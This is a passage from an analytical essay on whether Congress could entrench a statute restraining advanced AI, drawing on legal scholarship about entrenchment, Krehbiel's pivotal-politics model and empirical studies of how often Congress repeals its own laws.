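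The later Congress can decide whether smooth paths are worth the money, but under R* a simple majority has no way out, however much it is willing to spend. Michael Klarman, a law professor whom Posner and Vermeule quote, draws a related distinction between governing the present in ways that unavoidably affect the future and trying to control the future directly. Posner and Vermeule reply that entrenchment has present benefits too, such as making promises credible. This weakens Klarman's distinction, but a high cost is still different from a legal bar.

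Supporters of this view also point out that Congress delegates decisions to agencies, that it set up the Federal Reserve partly to protect low inflation from later politicians, and that courts follow their own precedents so that people can rely on them. These comparisons make it hard to object to every attempt to influence later legislatures, but they don't establish that Congress may use every method of doing so. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), the law professors Levinson and Sachs take up the wider question of which obstacles to political change harm democracy and which are ordinary politics.

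### Whether the Constitution leaves room for entrenchment

Posner and Vermeule's constitutional argument is mainly that no provision forbids one Congress to bind the next. Article I lists other things that Congress may not do, such as punishing people for acts that were legal when they committed them. The framers wrote down these prohibitions even though English lawyers already thought some of them applied to any legislature. Posner and Vermeule infer that a rule against entrenchment, which the framers did not write down, has less force.

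Doran objects that Congress has only the powers the Constitution grants, so the absence of a prohibition does not prove that a power exists. Posner and Vermeule can partly answer that Congress may pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers, and the Supreme Court has long read "necessary" to mean little more than useful. They would therefore consider a two-thirds clause permissible if it made a ban on large training runs more effective.

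Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, argue that the clause letting each chamber determine its own rules of proceeding bars Congress from binding its successors. (This John Roberts is a law professor, not the chief justice.) In their reading, the clause gives every Congress full control over how it passes laws, and an earlier Congress would take away part of that control if it could require a two-thirds vote for repeal.

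According to Doran, this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. The later House lacks full control if the House of 2027 can set voting rules for the House of 2031, but the earlier House lacks the power to make lasting rules if it can't. The clause does not specify which House should give way, and Chemerinsky had written in an earlier article with Catherine Fisk that it does not address timing. But this ambiguity doesn't help Posner and Vermeule either, because the clause gives no preference to the earlier Congress.

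The two sides also disagree about whether entrenchment amounts to amending the Constitution. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who argued in 1995 that a binding Senate rule against tax increases would work exactly like a constitutional ban on them. Posner and Vermeule reply that this matters only if nothing except a constitution can bind a legislature, which they deny. They add that the framers protected each state's equal vote in the Senate even against ordinary amendment, and they see no reason why legislators can't bind their successors in the same way. Doran thinks this example shows only that the framers accepted entrenchment in the Constitution itself.

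Since the text is inconclusive, history matters more. In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) argue that the framers adopted the existing Anglo-American practice against entrenchment, relying partly on early comments by Madison that other scholars had not discussed in this context. Posner and Vermeule cite Madison in support of entrenchment. In his 1790 letter to Jefferson, Madison divided political acts into constitutions, laws that the legislature could not revoke at will, and ordinary laws. But he described the irrevocable laws as involving stipulations, which fits public debts and contracts better than a policy such as a ban on bicycles.

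Posner and Vermeule also cite the laws that united England with Scotland and later Britain with Ireland. Parliament meant parts of these laws to be permanent, but it later overrode some of them. In 1869, for example, it ended the official status of the Church of Ireland, which the union of 1800 had promised to preserve forever. Posner and Vermeule still count the unions as successes because their terms lasted longer than many constitutions. The terms did last that long, but the churches they protected had powerful supporters, so it is hard to know how much the wording achieved. Overall, the history favors the orthodox rule, though less decisively than its defenders often assume.

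### Bad majorities and outdated laws

Roberts and Chemerinsky also object on practical grounds. They fear that a temporary radical majority could lock in its program and that later legislatures would be unable to respond to changes in public opinion and economic conditions.

Posner and Vermeule answer that a reckless majority can already do lasting harm by ordinary means. It could sell federal land cheaply, abolish the military or close departments that took decades to build expertise. Congress rarely does such things, and they expect it would entrench a law only when it had a strong consensus. Their proposal doesn't require a consensus, however, and a party with a bare majority that expected to lose the next election would have the most to gain from a two-thirds clause.

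They concede that entrenchment can prevent later legislators from using what they have learned, and would weigh this drawback against the benefits of commitment in each case. Doran agrees that the balance depends on the subject. He thinks firm commitments make sense for government borrowing, and flexibility makes sense where conditions change, as in national security. An AI restraint has features of both, because other governments would want a firm promise but the technology changes every few months.

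A further difficulty, which Gilbert (2019) identifies in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, is that entrenchment works badly when the costs of changing a law are fixed. Costs that grow with the size of the change strengthen the case for entrenchment. But only a major change to an outdated law justifies fixed costs, and entrenchment encourages only minor changes. This would be a serious problem for an AI law that measured danger by computing power. If developers found ways to build equally dangerous models with far less computing power, Congress might need to replace the whole test, and a two-thirds clause would make that very hard.

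### Requiring the same majority for passage and repeal

Rappaport and McGinnis think that entrenching a statute is unconstitutional, but as a matter of policy they support a strong presumption in favor of symmetric entrenchment. This means that a rule should bind later legislatures only if it passed by the same supermajority that it requires for repeal. They argue that a supermajority requirement improves the quality of what a legislature enacts, which compensates for the danger of making the result hard to undo. The requirement also stops a narrow majority from entrenching its own preferences.

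Under Posner and Vermeule's approach, 218 representatives, 51 senators and the president could enact the AI ban with a clause requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal it, once debate had ended in the Senate. Then 146 representatives or 34 senators could block repeal indefinitely. Under a symmetric rule, enacting the ban with that clause would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, the same numbers as a veto override. A ban that Congress enacted over President Trump's veto would therefore meet that requirement.

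Posner and Vermeule could reply that large majorities also make mistakes. Congress and the states adopted Prohibition by the supermajorities a constitutional amendment requires, then repealed it within fifteen years. Posner and Vermeule could add that a symmetric rule would keep Congress from making firm commitments in a crisis when the parties were closely divided. But that is also when a narrow majority is most likely to entrench something half the voters oppose. The symmetric proposal is the easier of the two to defend, though it would not make a two-thirds clause in an AI statute lawful. Rappaport and McGinnis think Congress would need a constitutional amendment for that.

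### Enforcement and the 2011 budget caps

No US court has adopted Posner and Vermeule's view. They take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes, and argue only that a later Congress would have a legal duty to obey them. In their view, if a later Congress repealed the bicycle ban with 55 percent of the vote, the repeal would be illegal even if no judge was willing to strike it down.

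Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, argues that the case for entrenchment is incoherent if it leaves out judicial enforcement. His objection has a reasonable answer if it is about what counts as law, because officials have constitutional duties that courts don't enforce. Senators in an impeachment trial, for example, are bound by the Constitution even though courts won't review the trial. The omission does more damage to the argument that entrenchment lets Congress make credible commitments. A duty that no court will enforce gives a lender or a foreign government much less assurance that Congress will keep its promise.

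Sterk also fears that special interests would use entrenchment to burden later generations. Posner and Vermeule reply that lobbyists might pay more for an entrenched favor but would then spend less defending it, so their total spending might not rise. Even if they are right about that, the public would be stuck with the favor for longer.

An Israeli case they cite gives some idea of what judicial enforcement would involve. One of Israel's basic laws guaranteed equality in elections, and changing that guarantee required the votes of at least 61 of the 120 members of parliament. In 1969 the country's Supreme Court barred the government from paying out money under a party-funding law that favored existing parties and had passed without the required majority. The precedent is of limited use in the United States because Israel's parliament writes basic laws as chapters of a future constitution,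 a role Congress does not have.

Doran tests the idea by asking what would have happened if the Budget Control Act of 2011 had prohibited any later Congress from repealing or changing its spending caps. The act capped much of federal spending for a decade and provided for automatic cuts if Congress exceeded the caps. Later Congresses loosened the caps two years at a time, for every year from 2014 to 2021.

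He concludes that the prohibition would have failed. Each chamber controls its own procedure, so Congress decides whether it has validly passed a law. If the Congress of 2013 had treated its looser caps as law, they would have been law, and the earlier prohibition would have constrained that Congress only to the extent that it chose to comply.

This may give Congress slightly too much authority. Posner and Vermeule distinguish between whether Congress has passed a bill and whether the resulting statute has legal force, and courts decide the second question whenever they strike down an unconstitutional law. In principle, a court could accept that Congress had passed the looser caps and still apply the old ones. But someone would have to bring the case. If Congress repealed an AI ban, the president who signed the repeal would be unlikely to prosecute companies under the old law. A challenge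 would more likely come from a private group, if the ban had given such groups a right to sue. The group would be asking judges to abandon a rule that the Supreme Court has treated as settled for two centuries.

Doran accepts that an unenforceable prohibition could still make later members hesitate. The history of the caps suggests that the effect would have been small, since Congress repeatedly loosened them through bipartisan agreements and could have lifted the prohibition in the same bills.

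## The view that procedure makes laws durable in practice

Courts would probably ignore a clause requiring two thirds of Congress to repeal an AI law, but 41 senators could still stop the repeal by refusing to end debate. Many political scientists think federal laws last in large part because of obstacles like this one, since changing a law requires several people and institutions to agree at the same time, and they seldom do.

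### Veto players

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a change in the law. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls them veto players, and argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes more stable as their number grows and as they disagree more. In Greece, a vote of parliament is enough to change a law. The United States has three veto players: the House, the Senate and the president.

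Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives the European Union as an example. For years, any member government could in practice block a measure in the Council of Ministers, where the governments vote. In 1987 the members began to decide many measures by a large majority, so a single government could no longer block them. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the members completed their single market within five years.

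An extra veto player does not always make a law harder to change. If the president's position falls between those of the House and the Senate, the president will also favor any change that both chambers prefer to the existing law. A party that controls all three therefore meets less resistance than one would expect from the number of steps required.

The filibuster provides some of the missing resistance. One party has rarely held 60 Senate seats since the present threshold took effect in 1975, so a major bill usually needs votes from both parties. Tsebelis uses this to explain the political scientist David Mayhew's finding that Congress passed about as many significant laws when the parties shared power as when one party held both Congress and the presidency.

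### Krehbiel's model of Congress

Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford, worked out in more detail whose agreement a bill needs. He published a formal version of his theory in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996) and a fuller one in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). Krehbiel pointed out that gridlock, which many commentators at the time blamed on divided government, was also common when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and that the bills that did pass usually had large bipartisan majorities. A theory in which a bare majority decides can't easily explain either fact.

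Krehbiel called his model "unabashedly elementary." It arranges all possible policies on an issue along a single line. For AI, the line might run from the strictest limits on the left to no limits on the right. Each legislator has a preferred point on the line and, given two policies, votes for the nearer one. The president chooses in the same way. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, gives the order in which they act:

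1. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, proposes a bill or leaves the law alone.
2. The senator whose vote decides cloture, called the filibuster pivot, lets the bill proceed or blocks it.
3. The president signs the bill or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, Congress can override by a two-thirds vote. The member whose vote decides the override is the veto pivot.

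In Krehbiel's model, the median legislator makes the proposal. Krehbiel assumes that members can freely offer amendments, so a majority would amend any other bill toward the median's position.

The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no coalition able to legislate can change. Congress can move a law outside the interval, but only as far as the pivot will accept. Suppose the existing law is at *q* and the pivot's preferred policy is *p*. The pivot will accept any bill at least as close to *p* as *q* is. The farthest such bill is 2*p* − *q*, the mirror image of the existing law on the other side of the pivot. The median gets their preferred policy if it lies within that limit, and otherwise has to settle for 2*p* − *q*.

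In *Revolving Gridlock*, Brady and Volden (1998) apply this reasoning to the federal minimum wage, which was $3.35 an hour at the start of 1989. From members' votes, they estimate that the veto pivot preferred a wage of $4.00. That member should have accepted anything up to $4.65, which is as far above $4.00 as $3.35 is below it. Congress passed a bill for $4.55, President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, and the override failed. Later that year Congress agreed to $4.25, the figure Bush had asked for.

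The model correctly predicts a limited increase, but it does not predict the failed override, because $4.55 was within the pivot's limit. Brady and Volden attribute the failed override to bargaining. Congress can try again after a veto, so a member may vote to sustain it in the hope of a better bill.

### Senators 1 to 100

In a simple model of how this affects a law's survival, senators are numbered from 1 on the left to 100 on the right. The model rests on the assumptions that senators on the left want stricter AI limits, that everyone votes, and that existing law matches one senator's position. Opponents want to move the law to the right by loosening it, and others want to move it to the left by tightening it.

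Under the filibuster alone, loosening the law takes 60 votes. If senators are numbered from left to right, the 60 most willing to loosen it are numbers 41 to 100, so senator 41 has to agree. If the law is already at or to the right of senator 41's position, senators 1 to 41 will refuse, and their 41 votes are enough to block cloture. Tightening the law takes the votes of senators 1 to 60. If the law is at or to the left of senator 60's position, senators 60 to 100 will refuse, and they also have 41 votes. The filibuster therefore protects any law between the positions of senators 41 and 60 from change in either direction.

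A right-wing president would veto any tightening. Overriding the veto takes 67 votes, which would have to come from senators 1 to 67, so senator 67 now decides whether a tightening passes. The president would sign a loosening, which still needs only 60 votes, so senator 41 decides whether it passes, as before. The protected range under this president runs from senator 41 to senator 67.

A left-wing president would veto any loosening. The 67 senators most likely to override the veto are numbers 34 to 100, so loosening the law needs senator 34's vote. Tightening it still needs senator 60's vote, so the protected range is 34 to 60. A law that is safe under both presidents has to be in both ranges, which overlap from 41 to 60.

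If a simple majority could end debate, 51 votes would be enough to pass a bill that the president supported. With senators numbered from most in favor of tightening the law to most in favor of loosening it, loosening would need the votes of senators 50 to 100, and tightening would need those of senators 1 to 51. The number of votes needed to override a veto would not change.

| Votes needed in the Senate | Safe under a right-wing president | Safe under a left-wing president | Safe under both |
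|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 to 67 | 34 to 60 | 41 to 60 |
| 51 | 50 to 67 | 34 to 51 | 50 to 51 |

Under simple-majority voting, then, only a law at the median, between the two middle senators, is safe under both presidents. These ranges hold for presidents with fairly extreme views. A right-wing president who was to the left of senator 67 would sign some bills that senator 67 opposed, which would narrow the range.

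With a 60-vote threshold, neither a left-wing nor a right-wing president could get a law at senator 45's position changed. With simple-majority voting, a left-wing president would protect the law with the veto, but under a right-wing president, the senators to its right could move it to the median. It would stay there until an election moved the median.

Supporters of an AI restraint would mostly worry about it being loosened. Under a right-wing president and a 60-vote threshold, any law at senator 41's position or to the right of it is safe from loosening. This favors moderate laws and laws that must win over many reluctant senators to pass. For Congress to enact a restraint over President Trump's veto, senator 67 would have to prefer it to no restraint. Such a law would probably be much weaker than its most committed supporters wanted, but easier to defend later.

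### What the House adds

The House must also agree to any change. It has no filibuster, so its median member decides whether it passes a bill that the president supports. If members are numbered from left to right, the median is member 218. Member 290 decides whether the House can tighten a law over a right-wing president's veto, and member 146 decides whether it can loosen one over a left-wing president's veto.

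Because either chamber can stop a bill, the House can widen the protected range but cannot narrow it. If the median House member's views match those of a senator between 41 and 60, the House adds nothing to the range that is safe under both presidents. If that member's views match senator 35's, the range widens to run from senator 35 to senator 60. If the Senate voted by simple majority, the range safe under both presidents would run between the medians of the two chambers.

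This protection is less reliable than the Senate's. Wiseman and Wright (2008) show that a legislature's median moves predictably toward whichever party wins the majority, by an amount that depends on the parties' size and unity. With 259 Democrats in the House, the median member (the 218th of 435) is a Democrat if members line up by party. If Republicans won 230 seats, the median member would be a Republican, and the House might join the president in trying to repeal the law.

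### Committees, floor time and inaction

Most repeal bills never get far enough to face a filibuster. A committee chair who supports an AI law can decline to schedule a repeal, and party leaders can keep it off the floor. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) note that leaders now have more tools to enforce discipline and structure the agenda.

In a rival to Krehbiel's theory, the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party's leaders use their control of the schedule to block bills that most of their members oppose. Suppose House members are numbered from left to right, 259 of them are Democrats, and an AI law matches the position of member 180. The 255 members to the right of that position would like to loosen the law, but most Democrats would not, so Democratic leaders would keep a bill to loosen it off the floor. Republican leaders would not have that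 reason to block the bill if their party held the majority. Gatekeeping therefore protects a law well while its supporters control the chamber, but much of that protection disappears when they lose control.

Floor time is also scarce. Overcoming two filibusters of a repeal bill could occupy the Senate for more than a week, leaving less time for nominations and spending bills. Brady and Volden point out that leaders often abandon a bill early to avoid spending time on a vote they expect to lose. In September 1988, Senate Democrats got 53 votes to end a filibuster against a minimum wage increase, seven fewer than they needed. They failed again the next day and soon dropped the bill for the year.

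A law without an expiry date stays in force unless Congress acts, so its defenders can preserve it by blocking a change at any stage of the legislative process. Uncertainty often helps them too. Brady and Volden argue that legislators avoid changes with unpredictable effects while voters are reasonably content, but may welcome the risk when the present policy looks bad. If voters came to blame an AI restraint for a recession, members might vote to loosen it even if they couldn't predict the effects.

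### Elections, cross-cutting views and side deals

The numbered example changes the president but keeps the same 100 senators, while an election can change both. Suppose 51 senators want AI limits at least as strict as the existing law. With a 60-vote threshold, ten of them could lose to candidates who wanted looser limits, and the remaining 41 could still block any loosening. With simple-majority voting, losing one seat would split the Senate 50 to 50, and a vice president who wanted looser limits could break the tie.

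If the parties divided cleanly over AI, the Democrats could fall from 56 seats to 41 and still block repeal on their own. A party doesn't normally lose that many seats in one election, but it could over several. Losing one more seat, which would give the Republicans 60, would matter a lot because the deciding vote on a filibuster would pass from the most conservative Democrat to the most liberal Republican. Their views might be very different now that few senators are near the center.

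Many seats can change hands without moving the pivots. Brady and Volden note that if ten liberals lost their seats to conservatives and ten conservatives lost theirs to liberals, the moderates between them might still cast the deciding votes. The 1980 elections, by contrast, brought in a Republican president and a much more conservative Congress. Policies that had been safe for years became open to change, and Congress passed a very large tax cut in 1981.

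Views about AI may not fit on the usual line from left to right, which is a harder problem for the model. A conservative senator who distrusts large technology companies might want strict limits, and a liberal from a state with many data centers might oppose them. Tsebelis's work suggests that when members disagree along more than one dimension, a chamber that votes by simple majority can form different coalitions behind different combinations of policies. Small changes may then be possible even when a law lies between the positions of the House, the Senate and the president. Supermajority rules allow fewer such changes, and sometimes none. For an AI law, these shifting coalitions would be more likely to produce a series of small exemptions than outright repeal.

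Magazinnik points out that Krehbiel's model also leaves out interest groups and pork, meaning spending for a member's home area. Brady and Volden accept that leaders can win a pivotal vote by offering a member something unrelated. For example, opponents of an AI restraint might attach a looser licensing rule to a bill that paid for a shipyard in senator 41's state. Senator 41 would prefer the stricter rule but might care more about the shipyard. In 1988, the Senate's Republican leader, Bob Dole, tied the minimum wage bill to the approval of President Reagan's remaining judicial nominees.

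Such trades make the edges of the gridlock interval less firm than they appear from the numbers. Forty-one votes against repeal protect a law only if those senators care enough about it to turn down other things they want. Leaders also have less to offer in trades when money is short. Brady and Volden think large budget deficits in the 1980s made gridlock worse partly for this reason.

### How well the model has done in tests

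Krehbiel's model predicts that Congress will pass fewer important laws when the gridlock interval is wide. For years researchers found only weak support for it. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, thought researchers had counted the wrong laws. The model concerns disputes between left and right, but lists of landmark laws include many that do not divide people that way, such as laws reorganizing government departments.

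Gray and Jenkins found that when the gridlock interval was wide, Congress passed fewer ideological laws, as Krehbiel's model predicts, but more non-ideological ones. The model also explained the number of ideological laws better than theories based on party leaders' control of the agenda. These results support the model but make its prediction for AI less certain. If an AI restraint did not divide Congress along ideological lines, a wide gap between left and right would do less to protect it.

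Woon and Cook (2015), in *Competing Gridlock Models and Status Quo Policies*, identified another weakness in earlier tests, which assumed that existing policies were spread evenly along the line. The theory itself implies otherwise, because Congress moves laws that lie outside the interval into it, and after a few years most remaining laws should be hard to change. A test that ignores this history will give a wrong estimate of how much Congress could have done.

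These tests mainly count new laws, which is somewhat different from measuring whether existing laws survive. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, studied major repeals from 1877 to 2012. They found that shifts in the gridlock interval had one of the largest effects on Congress's capacity to repeal laws. Repeals were also less likely when the House and Senate were further apart, as the model would predict.

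But parties mattered even more. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead's summary of the research, gives the example of the Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995. In their statistical model, a one-standard-deviation rise in that party's unity roughly tripled the probability of repeal. The same rise had no effect for a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade.

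The evidence supports the claim that the pivots slow repeal, but not the stronger claim that their positions alone determine which laws survive. A united party that has spent years promising to repeal an AI restraint would threaten it more than one might expect from the number of moderates in the Senate.

### The cost of the same protection

The procedures that protect a law from repeal also make it harder to pass. The rule that would let 41 senators block the repeal of an AI restraint in 2031 would also have let 41 senators block the restraint itself in 2027. Tsebelis observes that whether people like such stability depends on whether they like the existing policy. The United States currently has no statute requiring a license to develop advanced AI, and the need for 60 votes helps keep it that way.

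Enacting a restraint and repealing it need not be equally hard, since different presidents may be in office. If President Trump vetoed a restraint, its supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to enact it. If the next president disliked it, opponents could repeal it with 60 senators and 218 representatives. But supporters need fewer votes to block a law's repeal than to pass it. A restraint that 67 senators had enacted could lose the support of 26 of them and still have the 41 needed to block repeal.

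Congress would also have trouble repairing the law. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, most scholars take for granted that countries with more veto players are better at committing to a policy but worse at adapting it. Supporters of an AI restraint would want companies to believe that it would last, but they would also need to revise it as the technology changed.

The minimum wage shows what can happen when Congress can't agree on a revision. In 1977 Congress voted to raise the wage in steps, reaching $3.35 in 1981. Under Reagan, liberal senators could filibuster any cut, but supporters of an increase could not override his veto. The wage stayed at $3.35 while inflation reduced its purchasing power by about a quarter. This is policy drift, in which a law loses effect because the world changes and its text does not. Congress raised the wage only after its value had fallen so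 far that large majorities wanted an increase.

An AI restraint could drift in the same way. Suppose Congress limited the training of new models, and companies then found they could get equally dangerous abilities by running existing models in large teams. The law might have matched senator 50's position when Congress passed it, but its effect might now match senator 58's. Most senators would want to extend the limit to the new method. Senators 60 to 100 would be content with the weaker law, and their 41 votes could block the change.

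## The view that supporters, not procedure, keep laws alive

In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by a large majority. The act added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans. President Reagan would support it only if retirees paid for it themselves, so Congress raised their premiums and charged the richest up to $800 more. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would owe the $800. Support fell sharply, even among poorer retirees, who stood to gain the most. Patashnik and Zelizer recount in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that Congress repealed the act about a year later by another large majority.

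In 1989 the Senate still had the filibuster, Democrats still controlled Congress, and a Republican was still president. In Krehbiel's terms, the pivotal members had changed their minds, but his model takes members' preferences as given, so it doesn't explain why they change. A rival view, which starts with that question, holds that a law lasts if people and organizations come to gain from it and will fight to keep it. Without them, procedural obstacles may only delay the law's repeal.

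### Laws that create their own defenders

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the ways a law changes the politics around it. E.E. Schattschneider described one of these ways in a 1935 book on tariffs. A tariff kept certain industries in business, and those industries then fought to keep the tariff, while many of the firms it hurt closed or stopped opposing it.

Social Security, which Congress could repeal by an ordinary vote, is the standard example of a law kept alive by its supporters. Before Congress created the program in 1935, older Americans were not especially active or powerful in politics. The program gave them an income to protect, and they became a formidable lobby. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program."

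Roosevelt's plan was weak at first because workers began paying the payroll tax in 1937, but retirees would not receive monthly benefits until 1942. A separate program for the elderly poor was already paying out and winning more support. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how Congress responded in 1939 by moving the first payments up to 1940, raising benefits and extending them to surviving dependents.

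People who receive benefits from a program do not always defend it. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which gave cash to poor families, seems to have discouraged recipients from taking part in politics. Some scholars think this was partly because of recipients' experience with caseworkers. Congress abolished the program in 1996.

Levinson and Sachs call it functional entrenchment when politicians protect a policy, or their own hold on office, by political means instead of legal rules about voting or repeal. Politicians can strengthen allies or weaken opponents. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted bargaining by public-sector unions, which usually support Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Politicians can also change who belongs to the political community, for example through immigration law, or hand decisions to a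 court, agency or international body that they expect to be friendlier than a future Congress.

Levinson and Sachs argue that protecting a law by creating supporters for it works much like the formal entrenchment that courts condemn. Critics of a two-thirds clause usually object that it binds a later majority to a policy it rejects. A lobby strong enough to stop every repeal bill can do the same, yet no court would strike down a law for creating one. Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that wants its climate law to survive a change of power. It could try to make the statute unrepealable, or it could create tradable emissions permits, whose owners would lose money if Congress ended the system. Levinson and Sachs think politicians would regard these options as close substitutes.

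They add that forbidding only formal entrenchment can lead to worse laws. A carbon tax might reduce emissions more efficiently than tradable permits, but permits are valuable assets whose owners have a reason to oppose repeal, and a tax creates no such owners. A coalition that could not formally protect a carbon tax from repeal might choose permits for that reason alone.

The objection to Posner and Vermeule's gravel paths applies here too, since a lobby makes repeal harder without legally barring it. Levinson and Sachs admit that judges would struggle to police functional entrenchment. Almost any change in labor law helps one party, and a judge could not easily tell whether a program had become hard to repeal because of its lobby or because voters had come to like it. In practice, Congress is free to design an AI restraint so that it attracts defenders.

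### Airlines and taxes

Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why some reforms last and others do not. Two of his cases are airline deregulation in 1978 and the tax reform of 1986. Both took privileges away from organized industries to benefit the general public, and both passed with wide support from Republicans and Democrats.

For forty years before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge, which protected established airlines from competition. Congress then ended these controls, and a sunset clause in the same law closed the board a few years later. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, new low-fare carriers entered the market, and several old companies failed. The surviving companies had little reason to campaign together for the old system, and the agency that had run it no longer existed. The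 reform lasted even though passengers, its main beneficiaries, never became an organized force.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent and paid for this by closing loopholes. But the industries that lost their tax breaks still had their lobbyists, and Congress kept writing tax bills under the same rules. Even George H. W. Bush, who was vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president. By 2013, according to Patashnik and Zelizer, the tax code was again full of loopholes.

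This comparison supports the view that a reform lasts when it breaks up the opposition, but procedure may explain part of the difference. Congress can change taxes through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and did so to raise the top rate in 1990 and 1993. A bill to regulate airline fares again would normally have needed 60 votes there.

The bargains that help a law pass can also leave it with weak supporters. In the 1960s the Model Cities program was meant to concentrate money in about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing total funding. Each place then received too little money to be worth fighting for, and the program ended a few years later. Scheffler (2024) finds similar "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" behind the loss of several parts of the 2010 health-care law.

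### Super-statutes

Law professor William Eskridge and political scientist John Ferejohn offer a less material explanation. They use the term "super-statutes" for laws that set up a new principle or institutional framework, become accepted in public life over time, and influence how judges and officials treat other laws. Their examples include the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the Endangered Species Act of 1973.

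In their account, people defend such a law partly because years of public argument and official practice have changed what they want, not only because they benefit from it. Even former opponents may come to take its principle for granted. Few members of Congress today would propose letting restaurants turn away Black customers, although many voted against banning the practice in 1964.

This kind of respect protects a law better from Congress than from other institutions. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman wrote in 2007 that an all-out assault on the Voting Rights Act would take a political effort as great as the one that created it. In 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to disable one of the act's main provisions, which had required some states to get federal approval before changing their election rules.

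The idea of a super-statute is also hard to use for prediction, because a law counts as one only after it has lasted. A law restraining AI might become one if people came to see releasing an untested model as they now see selling an untested drug. But the law would first have to survive its early years, when few people would hold that view.

### How often Congress undoes its own laws

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. During a program's first ten years, the chance that Congress would end it was about 1 percent a year. The chance that it would end or change substantially was 4 to 5 percent a year, according to Patashnik in a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. At those rates, about one program in ten would be gone after a decade, and at least a third would be gone or substantially different.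 The risk declined after the first decade. Programs were also at greater risk when the party makeup of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created them.

These figures are only a rough guide to how long an AI restraint would last, because many programs end when Congress stops paying for them, while a prohibition stays in force without new money, even if nobody enforces it.

In the LegBranch blog post *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), the political scientist Jordan Ragusa described his study of when Congress first repealed any provision of landmark laws passed between 1951 and 2006. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after passage and then fell. Divided government in later years reduced the risk by 25 percent, and the risk was 20 percent lower when the party that enacted the law still held at least one chamber. Because he counted the loss of a single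 provision as a repeal, long laws look more fragile in his data than short ones.

The drop in risk after ten years fits the idea that laws need time to build a constituency. It could also occur simply because weak laws die early, which leaves laws that are stronger on average even if none of them has gained new supporters. That would not explain why the risk rises at first, which probably reflects elections, since the party that opposed a law often needs several years to return to power.

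The conditions under which a law passed also matter, but the studies disagree about how. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend a significant law if it had passed under divided government, if the House and Senate had disagreed strongly over it, or if many members had voted against it. Ragusa, by contrast, found that Congress was less likely to repeal laws passed under divided government, although the difference appeared only when he followed the laws for long enough.

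Both results could be right, because amendment and repeal are different events. A law that both parties negotiated may contain awkward compromises that need repair later, even if neither party wants to repeal it. President Trump is in office until January 2029, so any AI restraint the next Congress enacts would be a law of this kind. One might therefore expect Congress to revise it often but not repeal it quickly.

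Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who studied major repeals since 1877, found that laws were in the greatest danger when a united party returned to power after a long absence. They add that the partisan makeup of a law's support at passage matters separately from the number of votes. An AI law passed with 259 House votes, for example, is more likely to survive if 150 come from Democrats and 109 from Republicans than if all come from Democrats. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik says this is because a party that opposed a law as a group has an organization ready to keep fighting it.

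Ragusa and Birkhead also found that Congress is especially likely to repeal tax laws and laws it made for a war, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015). An AI restraint passed in response to an emergency might look as out of date as a wartime law once the emergency had faded.

*Congress in Reverse* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2020) takes the argument beyond which party is in power. It compares repeals with other kinds of bills over sixty years and finds that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, suggests that a repeal leaves less room for bargaining because it restores what existed before, whereas the sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms to win votes. The law's beneficiaries and the party that takes credit for it also resist repeal. This is another reason to expect exemptions to an AI restraint more than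 outright repeal.

The two also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. If so, good results would do little to protect an AI law from a hostile party. The political scientist David Mayhew, whom Patashnik and Zelizer quote, thinks that whether a policy seems to work may matter most. The disagreement is partly about measurement, since a policy that works well may attract supporters and never face a serious repeal attempt.

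None of these studies directly measured whether a law had organized beneficiaries. A more recent study by Stuart Kasdin comes closer by comparing programs according to how Congress pays for them. Programs that worked through entitlements or the tax code survived better than others, while health and social welfare programs survived less well. But a strong constituency doesn't always save a program. Ragusa thought the clean-energy tax credits of 2022 had a good chance of surviving, partly because 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to end them prematurely, yet Congress cut many of them short in 2025.

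Supporters and procedure often work together. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic policy. One ended Prohibition, which a constitutional amendment protected. Another failed to repeal section 14(b) of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, an ordinary statute. That section lets states ban contracts that require workers to join or pay a union. Nine Democratic platforms between 1948 and 1980 called for repealing all or part of the act.

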